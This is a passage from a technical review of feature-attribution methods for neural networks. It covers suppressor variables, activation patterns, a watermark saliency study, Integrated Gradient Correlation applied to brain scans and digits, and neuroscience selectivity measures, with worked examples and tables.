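The $y$ in these formulas can be the label or the model's output. If it is the label, the map does not depend on the model, so it is the same for an excellent network, a poor one and one with random weights. If it is the output, the map changes when the predictions change, but it still does not show which features produced them. In the earlier example, where two features are nearly identical and the model uses only one, both correlate with the output almost equally.

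If a map of correlations with the label scores as well as Integrated Gradients on some benchmark, a high score there is not evidence that a method describes the model, since a map that ignores the model can get one too. Integrated Gradients may still be correct, because an accurate model relies on informative features, so a correct map of the model may mark the same pixels as a correct map of the data. The two maps may also differ despite their equal scores, because they can make different mistakes. A better benchmark would include several models that use different features of the same data.

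Researchers sometimes compare the maps themselves instead of their benchmark scores. In brain imaging, they commonly calculate the correlation between an attribution map and a statistical map of group differences. Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026), in *Latent space projections and atlases, a cautionary tale in deep neuroimaging*, warn that coefficients around 0.5 can arise even when the marked regions overlap little, because brain maps have many voxels and nearby voxels have similar values. They recommend also measuring the overlap directly.

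### A suppressor variable worked through

Maps of what a model uses and maps of what is informative differ most clearly for suppressor variables. In the first section's example, the features are $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, and the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the target $s$ exactly. Let the signal $s$ and the disturbance $d$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

On its own, $x_1$ explains half the variance of the target and $x_2$ explains none. Together they explain all of it, which is why a good model needs both. The usual ways of scoring the two features give these results:

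| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Rise in mean squared error when the feature is set to zero | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in mean squared error when its values are shuffled | 4 | 2 |
| Correlation with the target | 0.71 | 0 |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0 |

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* derives general formulas for a similar problem with two classes and an adjustable correlation between the noise in the two features. Removing or shuffling the suppressor increases the error whenever that correlation is not zero. Removal tests therefore give higher scores to maps that mark suppressors, and a correlation map tends to score lower than such maps even if the user wants to know where the signal is.

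A linear classifier can give a suppressor more weight than an informative feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels. The first correlates with the class at 0.83, and the second at 0.04, which is only sampling error. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first.

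### Turning weights into an activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues explain such weights by distinguishing two questions. A model's weights describe how to extract the signal from the features, which includes cancelling noise. An activation pattern describes how strongly the extracted signal appears in each feature. To get the pattern from the weights, one multiplies them by the covariance matrix of the features. In the example,

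$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The suppressor gets zero because its own variance and its covariance with $x_1$ cancel. Haufe and colleagues proved that this pattern, divided by the output's variance, is the only one that leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the output when the data are written as pattern times output plus remainder.

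For a linear model, $\Sigma w$ is the covariance of each feature with the model's output. An activation pattern is therefore a map of correlations with the output, without the division by standard deviations. For ordinary least-squares regression, replacing the output with the label gives the same pattern up to a constant factor, so the pattern describes only the data, even though its formula contains the model's weights.

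Skipping the division matters when noise is uneven. If the variance of $d$ in the example rises from 1 to 9, the correlation of $x_1$ with the target falls from 0.71 to 0.32, while the covariance stays at 1. Haufe and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations with 64 channels, where a strong disturbance overlapped with part of the signal. They measured how well each map correlated with the true pattern of the signal:

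| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Activation patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Covariance with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Correlation with the label | 0.87 |
| Classifier weights, three versions | 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76 |

The worst of the three sets of weights came from a classifier without regularisation, which is a penalty on large weights. Regularisation helped, but even a sparse set of weights marked a corner that contained only the disturbance.

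### How attribution methods handle suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues ran a similar simulation with attribution methods in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They created 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The signal appeared in two patches on the left and the disturbance in two patches at the top. The signal and disturbance overlapped in the upper left corner, so the upper right contained only the disturbance. They then trained linear classifiers, which are the best possible kind for such data.

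They measured selectivity as the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel gets a higher absolute score than a randomly chosen uninformative one. Random scores would give 0.5. With the strongest signal, when the classifiers were almost always right, activation patterns came close to 1. The correlation map came second and varied more between datasets. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, while LIME and two methods based on shuffling stayed near 0.6. LRP and the shuffling methods scored the corner with only the disturbance much higher than the corner with only the signal.

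The design of this test largely explains why the activation pattern succeeded. The test counted pixels as correct where the signal pattern was not zero, and the activation pattern estimates the signal pattern. The failures of the other methods are more informative because they show how often these methods can give high scores to pixels that carry no information about the class.

In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) extended activation patterns to deep networks. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is a small linear model with its own pattern. They estimated this pattern from the covariance between the unit's inputs and its weighted sum. Because a ReLU discards negative sums, their preferred version used a separate pattern for positive ones.

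Their method PatternNet then runs the usual backward pass with these patterns in place of the weights. A companion method, PatternAttribution, uses the product of weight and pattern. With the earlier values $s = 3$ and $d = 5$, gradient times input gives (8, −5), and PatternAttribution gives (3, 0). Both sum to the output of 3, but only PatternAttribution leaves out the disturbance.

To test the patterns on the network VGG-16, Kindermans and colleagues subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's inputs and measured how well the remainder predicted the unit's sum. The patterns removed much more of the information than the weights did. In the higher layers, the weights were hardly better than random directions. This suggests that the need to cancel noise also shapes the weights of real networks, although the patterns had an advantage because they were designed to do well on this measure.

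In a removal test with patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the version with separate patterns lowered the network's confidence fastest. The simple linear pattern, the direct counterpart of the one for linear models, did worse than the weights and beat only a random order. A method that is exactly right for a linear model can evidently do badly when applied to each unit of a deep network.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* also reports that the maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution for a single image looked almost the same as their maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled that image. The maps may therefore mostly describe the training data, which would make them less useful for explaining a single prediction.

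### Should a map mark suppressors?

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* argues that it should not, and gives a medical example. Suppose a disease raises the level of a marker in the blood, and the normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a high score. A doctor may then wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease or, knowing that it does not, may distrust a good model.

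Suppressors can also lead to useless advice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* notes that explanations of how to change a prediction may include changes to suppressors, which can have no effect on the target in the real world. In the example with inputs 8 and 5, lowering $x_2$ to 4 raises the prediction from 3 to 4, but the signal stays at 3.

Such a change would also rarely occur naturally. If the disturbance falls by 1, both features fall by 1 and the prediction stays the same. The earlier objection to removal tests, that they use inputs unlike the training data, applies here too.

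The opposing view is that a map should describe the model, and the model does use $x_2$. A faulty sensor would ruin the predictions, and so would a change in how the disturbance affects the two features. For example, if $x_1$ becomes $s + 2d$, the model's output becomes $s + d$. The gradient shows that the model relies on $x_2$, which makes both problems possible, but the activation pattern (1, 0) does not. Even *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* accepts that measuring a feature's influence on the output can help with debugging, but considers it insufficient without the distribution of the data.

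The same disagreement exists within SHAP. To calculate a Shapley value, the method needs the model's average output when some features are unknown. It can fill in the unknown features independently of the known ones, or with values that are typical given the known ones. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* cites Janzing and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that the second option is flawed. The example shows what is at stake. The table gives the Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at the inputs 8 and 5, if $s$ and $d$ are normally distributed:

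| How SHAP fills in unknown features | Model $x_1 - x_2$ | Model $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | (8, −5) | (8, 0) |
| Given the known features | (3.5, −0.5) | (5.5, 2.5) |

Filling in the features independently gives the suppressor a large score in the first model, but correctly gives $x_2$ a score of zero in the second model, which doesn't use it. Filling them in based on the known features shrinks the suppressor's score without removing it, and gives $x_2$ a nonzero score in the second model. Wilming and colleagues used a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations, and it still marked the corner that contained only the disturbance.

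*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* proposes a compromise: keeping only the features that are both informative and marked by an ordinary attribution method. This removes the false positives but also hides the model's dependence on $x_2$. Showing an attribution map next to a correlation map would keep both pieces of information. A feature that scores high only in the attribution map may be a suppressor, and one that scores high only in the correlation map may be informative but unused.

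### Where testing one feature at a time fails

A feature with a high attribution score and no correlation with the target is not always a suppressor, however. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the class depend on whether they match, a rule known as XOR:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | match |
| −1 | −1 | match |
| 1 | −1 | no match |
| −1 | 1 | no match |

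$x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 1 half the time in both classes, so their correlations with the class and their t statistics are zero, and no other test of a single feature can detect that they matter. But together they determine the class, so any accurate model has to use both.

This is a serious problem for the rule that an important feature must be statistically associated with the target by itself. Applied strictly, the rule excludes $x_1$ and $x_2$ along with the suppressors. For the XOR task in XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues count the pixels of both planted figures as important and state that this agrees with the rule, but none of those pixels would qualify if tested individually. A workable definition has to consider features jointly, and then it needs another way to exclude suppressors, which are also informative in combination with other features.

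Correlation misses some nonlinear rules that other tests of a single feature can detect. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How good neural networks interpretation methods really are?*, use a rule that labels points in a square as positive if they lie on a ring around the centre. By symmetry, each coordinate has zero correlation with the class. But by their formula, a point is positive 46 percent of the time if its first coordinate is 0.5 and 71 percent of the time if it is 0.2, so a test for any kind of dependence can detect the relationship.

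Attribution methods can also fail where correlation fails. Passemiers and colleagues hid the few relevant features of the ring, XOR and related rules among up to about 2,000 random ones, with 1,000 observations per dataset. They concluded that methods for interpreting neural networks were still far from reliable in this setting. Training may explain part of the difficulty, since a network that has not learned the rule will not necessarily rely on the right features.

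Objects whose position varies between images cause a different failure. Suppose each image has ten pixels arranged in a circle, two of them bright. The bright pixels are adjacent in one class and separated by one pixel in the other, and their position on the circle is random. Every pixel is bright in 20 percent of the images of each class, so the correlation map is zero everywhere. Yet in any single image, the two bright pixels are the obvious evidence for the class. If an object with varying position appears in only one class, the correlations are nonzero but small, and they are spread over all the positions the object can take.

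A correlation map is the same for every input, so it is a fair comparison for maps that summarise a whole dataset, such as those from Integrated Gradient Correlation, or for tasks where the relevant features stay in one place. Outperforming it on photographs with objects in varying positions is only weak evidence in favour of an attribution method.

### The watermark study of 2026

The argument about suppressors rests on the assumption that attribution scores mainly reflect what the model has learned. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, February 2026) tested this assumption with a famous case in mind. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that LRP marked a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in one class than in the other, so researchers took the map as evidence that LRP can reveal what a network has learned. But a map might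 mark a watermark simply because it stands out.

The study used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent, light-coloured watermark. There were three training conditions:

- In the confounded condition, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced condition, half of the images in each class had it.
- In the remaining condition, no training image had it.

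Clark and colleagues trained 25 small convolutional networks in each condition and tested them on new images of all three kinds. The table gives the probability that a network scores a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, in percent:

| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | No watermark in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
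| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

In the first row, the confounded networks' performance fell sharply once the watermark no longer indicated the class, which shows that they relied on it. If attribution scores follow informativeness, the watermark should score much higher for these networks than for the balanced ones.

To check this, the researchers made two versions of each of 1,440 test images, one with the watermark and one without. They divided the average absolute score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, so a value of 1 means that the area scores no higher than the image as a whole. They tested five attribution methods with default settings: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of LRP. They compared these with two maps made without the network, the output of a Laplace edge detector and the raw image.

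The first three columns of numbers below give the average result for images with the watermark. The last two give the percentage of the variation in the results that each factor explains ($R^2$). One factor is whether the test image has the watermark, and the other is whether the training was confounded or balanced.

| Map | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training | $R^2$, watermark in test image | $R^2$, confounded or balanced |
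|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63 | 2 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67 | 3 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54 | 3 |
| Edge detector | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 39 | 0 |
| Raw image | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 51 | 0 |

The area scored well above 1 in every condition with the watermark, but close to 1 in most cases without it. Whether the watermark had been informative in training barely changed the score. The change was statistically significant for all five methods, but with this many images even a tiny change would be. A watermark in a random position gave similar results.

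The researchers then repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures and the task were the same, and the new networks were about as accurate as the originals. But for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the score of its area in all three conditions. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal in the confounded and balanced conditions. For Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the score.

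This reversal probably comes from multiplying by the input. Suppose a model's output equals the brightness of one pixel, which is 0.9. Gradient times input gives a score of 0.9. If the colours are inverted, the pixel's value becomes 0.1, an equivalent model outputs 1 minus that value, and the score becomes −0.1. This score is nine times smaller in magnitude, although the two models treat every picture in the same way. Integrated Gradients with a reference input of zero gives the same two scores.

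In a second study, the researchers changed the lightness of whole images in a set of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, describing each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded training set, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter, and in the baseline set all images had the same distribution of lightness. The networks trained on the confounded set again depended on the change, since their performance fell from 96.8 to 64.3 on balanced images.

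This time the measure was the score of the lightness values relative to the average score of all three kinds of value. For four of the five methods, lightness scored higher in brighter test images and lower in darker ones, regardless of how the network was trained. With deconvolution, the changes in lightness affected the score only for the confounded networks, where lightness scored higher in both darkened and brightened images, as it should for a method that follows informativeness.

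Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mainly on how much a feature stands out and are largely independent of the model. The evidence for the first claim is good, at least for these methods and this type of network, but the second claim is too strong. Watermarks received clearly higher scores in networks trained without them than in the other networks, and this difference in training explained between 3 and 33 percent of the variation, depending on the method and the comparison.

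Those higher scores may be correct. In the last row of the performance table, networks trained without watermarks did worse when the test images had them, and worst when the watermark was mostly on dogs. The watermark therefore seems to have pushed their outputs toward "cat". A map of what the model uses should mark a feature that affects its output, even if the feature is uninformative. Balanced networks may also have used the watermark as a suppressor, to correct the pixels it covered. The study shows that the five methods cannot separate informative watermarks from uninformative ones, but it did not measure how much each network's output depended on the watermark in each image.

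The researchers also acknowledge that they did not control the animals, which may have received equally high or higher scores, and that they tested only one type of network. Still, the results give reason for caution about benchmarks with conspicuous planted features. These results agree with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that SHAP assigned a much larger share of its scores to watermarks than to blurred regions. Clark and colleagues recommend planting informative features that match their surroundings in brightness and contrast.

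Simple statistics would have detected the difference between the training sets that the attribution methods missed. The correlation between having a watermark and being a dog is 0.6 in the confounded set and 0 in the balanced one. To test whether a network has learned to use the watermark, one can correlate the watermark's presence with the network's output on balanced test images, where the label doesn't create a correlation between the two. Both checks require someone to suspect the watermark first, and an attribution map that highlights whatever stands out can still help with that.

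## Attribution over a whole dataset

A correlation map summarises a dataset in one picture, and scientists often want the same kind of summary from a deep network. Pierre Lelièvre and Chien-Chung Chen wrote *Integrated Gradient Correlation* with these scientists in mind. A neuroscientist, for example, may ask where the visual cortex represents the contrast of an image, or which part of an image a group of neurons responds to. Both questions are about a whole dataset rather than a single scan or picture.

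### When one map makes sense

A single map makes sense only if each feature means the same thing in every input. This holds for voxels in aligned brain scans, genes in patient data and pixels in images of centred digits. But a cat can appear anywhere in a photograph, so an average of many correct maps would be a blur. Lelièvre and Chen exclude photograph classification for this reason.

Brain data meet the condition only roughly. In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) point out that activity with the same role can occur in somewhat different places in different people.

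If objects appear in different places from image to image, one can average scores by part name instead of by position. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) uses a second network to label parts of each image, such as "eyes" or "mane". It averages the scores within each part, takes the absolute value, and then averages across images for each part name. The result depends on how images without the part are treated. A part that averages 0.5 in the 10 of 100 images where it appears gets a final score of 0.5 if the other images are skipped and 0.05 if they count as zero.

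They tested this on networks trained to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark added to a random corner of some zebra training images. The watermark stood out among the 12 named parts once about 15 percent of the zebra images had it. Accuracy revealed the watermark's effect only at much higher percentages. Even at 25 percent, watermarking the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6 points.

The watermark's rank changed with the training data. This is better evidence than a high score in one network, because Clark and colleagues found that watermarks score highly even when they are uninformative. But Hinns and Martens put "watermark" on the list of parts themselves, and someone who doesn't suspect a shortcut might not list it.

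### How averages cancel

Even with fixed positions, a plain average can hide what a model uses. The first section showed this for the suppressor $x_2$ in the model $f = x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$. Suppose $s$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, which gives four equally likely inputs. The table shows the Integrated Gradients scores with a reference input of zero.

| $s$ | $d$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Score of $x_1$ times $s$ | Score of $x_2$ times $s$ |
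|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Mean | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both mean scores are zero. If the reference inputs come from the dataset itself, the mean Integrated Gradients score over all pairs of input and reference is zero for every feature of every model. The scores cancel because swapping the input and the reference reverses the sign of the score, and each pair occurs in both orders.

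The mean absolute value is 1 for both features here, so it doesn't distinguish the signal from the suppressor. Taking absolute values also prevents noise from averaging out. If 2,000 irrelevant features have a mean absolute score of 0.01 each, they add up to 20, ten times the total of two relevant features with a score of 1 each.

The last two columns of the table multiply each score by the target before averaging, which keeps the sign and prevents the scores for $x_1$ from cancelling out. A teaching notebook by Potts similarly explains the score of each input's actual class, so evidence for the right answer always counts as positive. Its classifier had three informative features, with mean attributions of 0.65, 0.67 and 0.71, and two uninformative ones, with mean attributions of −0.02 and −0.01.

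Averages also hide failures. Rao, Böhle and Schiele addressed this in 2022 with AggAtt, which sorts the maps by how well they locate the correct region and averages them within groups, with small groups at the top and bottom. If 95 of 100 maps mark the right region and five mark the wrong one, the overall average looks fine, but the five failures are visible in the bottom group. Sorting requires a known correct region, so AggAtt can be used to evaluate attribution methods but not to help a neuroscientist decide where to look.

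### From completeness to a correlation

Integrated Gradient Correlation (IGC) turns the idea of multiplying by the target into a score with a fixed scale. Let $\phi_j(x)$ be the Integrated Gradients score of feature $j$, averaged over reference inputs from the dataset. Let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over the dataset, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be means and standard deviations. The derivation has three steps:

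1. By completeness, the scores for one input add up to the difference between its output and the average output:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(x) = f(x) - \mu_f$$

2. The correlation between the model's outputs and the true values $y$ is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-\mu_f)(y-\mu_y)\big]}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_y}$$

3. Substituting the sum for $f(x)-\mu_f$ splits the correlation into one term per feature:

$$\rho = \sum_j \mathrm{IGC}_j, \qquad \mathrm{IGC}_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_j(x)\,(y-\mu_y)\big]}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_y}$$

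Changing the reference input shifts the sum in the first step by a constant. This constant drops out because $y-\mu_y$ averages to zero, so the total is always $\rho$. The individual scores can still change if the model is non-linear.

The scores are additive, so a researcher can sum them over any brain region and compare regions, targets or models on the same scale. Other averages lack such a scale. Hinns and Martens note that an earlier method's average score of 15 for part of an image means nothing until one compares it with another score.

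The IGC software, described in *igc.IntGradCorr*, can check that the scores sum to the correlation. This check catches approximation errors but cannot confirm that the right features got the credit, because a map that gave every feature the same share of $\rho$ would also pass. In the software's *User Guide*, the target is the mean of five random numbers, so all five are equally informative. The example includes no training step, and the small network's scores are 0.32, −0.21, 0.05, −0.08 and 0.03, which sum to a correlation of only 0.11. IGC therefore describes how this particular network uses the features, not how informative they are.

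### What IGC adds to a correlation map

For a linear model with weights $w_j$, the Integrated Gradients score is $w_j$ times the feature's distance from its mean. The formula then becomes

$$\mathrm{IGC}_j = \frac{w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,y)}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_y} = \frac{w_j\,\sigma_j}{\sigma_f}\;r_j$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation and $r_j$ is its score in the correlation map. IGC multiplies the correlation map by a measure of how strongly the model relies on each feature. For least-squares regression, dividing the result by $\rho$ gives a measure of importance that the statistician John Pratt proposed in 1987.

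IGC gives a feature zero if the model ignores it or if it has no correlation with the target. A suppressor therefore gets zero in a linear model, even though the model uses it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* proposes, as a compromise, keeping only features that are both informative and marked by an attribution method. IGC does this automatically for linear models. The next table compares the two maps in three simple cases, each with a model that predicts the target perfectly.

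| Case | Correlation map | IGC |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ is a suppressor, $f = x_1 - x_2$ | (0.71, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical, $f = x_1$ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| XOR, $f = x_1x_2$ with values of 1 and −1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The XOR result is the strongest argument for IGC over a correlation map. With reference inputs from the dataset, Integrated Gradients gives each feature an attribution of $x_1x_2/2$, which correlates with the target even though neither feature does on its own.

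The same calculation shows that IGC can mark a suppressor in a non-linear model. Suppose the disturbance $d$ is 1 or −1 and multiplies the signal $s$, so $x_1 = sd$ and $x_2 = d$. The model $x_1x_2$ recovers $s$, and $x_2$ gets a score of 0.5, although it contains only the disturbance.

An IGC score also differs from the performance that a model would lose without the feature. In the first row, a model that uses $x_1$ alone reaches a correlation of 0.71. Adding $x_2$ raises this to 1, but IGC attributes all of the improvement to $x_1$.

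### Brain scans and digits

Lelièvre and Chen first applied IGC to the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans of eight people who looked at more than 70,000 different images over a year. They trained a six-layer network to predict an image's contrast and the slope of its frequency spectrum from activity at nearly 20,000 points on the visual cortex of each hemisphere. The slope describes how quickly the strength of fine detail falls off. Because the same point can behave differently in different people, the network also received the participant's identity. Its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.56 for contrast and 0.59 for the slope.

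The scores for contrast were strongly positive in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and negative in the next areas, V2 to V4. The scores for the slope were spread more evenly, with more weight in higher areas. Lelièvre and Chen call such patterns selective, meaning that some regions contribute much more than others and that the pattern suits the task. They judge this by eye rather than measuring it against regions known to be relevant.

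Lelièvre and Chen think that V2 and V3 have negative scores because these areas correct V1 where it overestimates the contrast. On this interpretation, the network would not do better without V2 and V3, even though all the scores add up to the correlation.

A small change to the suppressor example shows that this is possible. If $x_2 = d + 0.5s$, the model $2(x_1 - x_2)$ recovers $s$ exactly. The IGC scores are 2 and −1, yet without $x_2$ the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.71. A negative score can also mark a harmful feature. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two measurements of $s$ with independent noise as strong as the signal, and a badly trained model computes $x_1 - 0.2x_2$. The scores are 0.77 and −0.15, and dropping $x_2$ raises the correlation from 0.62 to 0.71. The sign alone doesn't show whether a feature helps or harms, so the explanation for V2 and V3 is plausible but needs a removal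 test.

The second application reversed the direction and predicted brain activity from images. For four points in V1, the predictions correlated with the measured activity at 0.34, 0.45, 0.22 and 0.63. The IGC maps marked compact areas of the image that roughly matched the receptive fields found with the traditional method. This is the best evidence for IGC in the paper because the traditional estimates come from a separate procedure. But four points is a small sample, and a simple correlation between local contrast and brain activity might have found the same areas.

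The third application used a network that recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy. Lelièvre and Chen made one map per digit, using the correlation between the predicted probability of that digit and a label of 1 or 0. High scores mostly followed the average outline of each digit, but some lay outside it, as in the empty centre of the 0. This makes sense because ink in the centre would be evidence against a 0. A black reference input would have hidden these scores by giving the empty pixels of each image a score of zero, whereas reference images from the dataset often have ink there.

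They also outlined the pixels most likely to differ between a digit and the others. Many high scores fell inside these outlines, but some fell outside. They infer from this that the network uses relationships between pixels. The high scores outside the outlines could also be errors, and a visual overlay is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The maps changed little when the network had no convolutions or when it used ReLU units. Replacing Integrated Gradients with Shapley values also made a negligible difference on 1,000 images. The result is therefore stable across these changes, though different methods can produce the same error.

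### Testing a ranking of features

A dataset-wide map is easier to test than a map of one image, because it ranks the features only once. A suitable benchmark would work like this:

1. Rank all features on the training data with IGC, mean absolute attribution, correlation with the label, a t-test and a random order.
2. Keep only the top $k$ features, or remove them.
3. Measure accuracy on new data, once with the original model and once with a model retrained on the remaining features.
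4. Repeat for many values of $k$ and several training runs.

Retraining has fewer confounds here than in ROAR. The experimenter can delete the features instead of replacing them with a fill value. The same features are also missing from every input, so the shape of the removed region cannot reveal the class.

As with ROAR, a retrained model's accuracy depends on the information left, not on what the original model used, so the two accuracies may favour different maps. Suppose ten identical voxels together contribute 0.5 to the correlation and the model relies on them equally. IGC gives each of them 0.05, so they rank below a single voxel with 0.1, even though a retrained model would need only one of the ten to get all their information. The correlation map can instead rank redundant voxels too high, filling its top ten places with copies of the same voxel.

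Both maps can also score worse because they leave out a suppressor. We can show this by adding a third feature to the original example, $x_3 = s + 3e$, where $e$ is independent noise with the same variance as $s$ and $d$. The correlation map ranks $x_1$ first and $x_3$ second, and a model trained on these two features reaches a correlation of 0.73 with the target. A model trained on $x_1$ and the suppressor $x_2$ would reach 1.

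No published study seems to have compared IGC, or any other dataset-wide attribution map, with correlation and t-test rankings in this way. Results from conventional feature selection suggest that these rankings would be a much stronger baseline than a random order. *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark for real-world tabular data, includes an F-test, which ranks features in the same order as the absolute value of $t$ when there are two classes. On data about whether customers accept insurance quotes, at one of the benchmark's limits on the number of features, random selection scored 0.725, the F-test 0.885 and a decision tree's ranking 0.944.

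Passemiers and colleagues ran the closest existing test of attribution, in which they hid a few relevant features among random ones. They ranked features by mean absolute attribution on held-out data. The competing methods included a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and mRMR, which looks for features that share much information with the label and little with each other. The table gives the percentage of relevant features among the top $p$, where $p$ is the number of relevant features, averaged over datasets with up to 2,048 features. The percentage expected from a random ranking follows from the dataset sizes.

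| Ranking | Ring | XOR | Ring and XOR | Ring, XOR and sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random level | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 |
| Gradient | 26 | 54 | 35 | 56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 24 | 53 | 35 | 55 |
| mRMR | 100 | 13 | 82 | 75 |
| Random forest | 100 | 55 | 89 | 85 |

Integrated Gradients clearly outperforms mRMR on XOR, where no feature is informative alone, but does worse on every other dataset. Mutual information, which detects any kind of dependence between one feature and the label, also found every relevant feature on the ring dataset. A simple test of one feature at a time can therefore work far better than attribution, as long as it can detect nonlinear relationships.

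Much of the poor performance is due to the networks, which predicted hardly better than chance on the ring data with more than 32 features. The scores therefore measure the network and the attribution method together. A scientist looking for genes needs to know how well the two work in combination, but the scores are weak evidence of whether the maps describe the networks correctly.

### Agreement between maps and other substitutes

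When the correct attribution is unknown, some researchers measure how well attribution methods agree. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for models of brain waves, scores each recording channel over a whole population with several methods and averages the rank correlation over all pairs of methods. If the methods disagree, it recommends the one that does best in faithfulness tests such as removal. High agreement shows that the conclusion does not depend on the choice of method, but the conclusion can still be wrong. In the ring test by Passemiers and colleagues, all ten attribution methods performed similarly but found only 23 to 27 percent of the relevant features.

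*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes a method that divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attribution over the dataset, and compares the rankings of three models. Permutation tests then shuffle the data many times to check whether a similarity or difference between the rankings is larger than chance alone would produce. Unlike a single averaged heatmap, this guards against mistaking noise for a pattern.

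McClure and colleagues criticise the brain-imaging practice of judging attribution maps by their similarity to maps of average activation, because average activation does not show where more activity would count against a class. They instead compare attribution maps with the typical activity for one class minus the average over all classes. For example, with three classes and an activation of 1 in active regions, a region active only in class A gets 2/3 for that class, a region active in A and B gets 1/3, and a region active in all three gets zero.

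By this measure, the quality of the maps varied widely between methods, even when the models predicted equally well. Training the models to resist small adversarial changes improved the maps of both linear and non-linear models. But the ground truth used for scoring is itself a map of class differences, so on synthetic data with the regions in fixed places, subtracting class averages could score almost perfectly without training a model. One of the synthetic datasets shifts the regions separately for each participant, so a single group map fits less well and methods that respond to the individual input could do better.

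## Measures taken from neuroscience

Neuroscientists also study selectivity, usually of a neuron or a brain region. In the usual procedure, described by He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), researchers look for parts of the brain that respond more in one condition than in another, for example to faces more than to objects. They map which inputs such a part responds to, then damage it or switch it off to test whether the function depends on it. Work on attribution maps has borrowed from this research, but mostly without the final, causal step.

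### The selectivity index and d′

The selectivity index compares a neuron's average responses $A$ and $B$ to two kinds of stimulus:

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{A-B}{A+B}$$

If responses cannot be negative, the index runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no preference. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* (2020) counts a network unit as face-selective if its index exceeds 1/3, meaning the unit responds more than twice as strongly to faces as to other objects.

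A related measure, d′ ("d-prime"), divides the same difference by the pooled standard deviation of the responses:

$$d' = \frac{A-B}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}}$$

*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) uses d′ to find face-selective cells. *Auditory processing in the zebra finch midbrain* (2020) points out that an index based only on average responses ignores their variability, while d′ does not show how strong the responses are.

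To apply both measures to an attribution map, let $A$ be the mean score inside the relevant region and $B$ the mean score outside it. This is an illustration, not an established benchmark.

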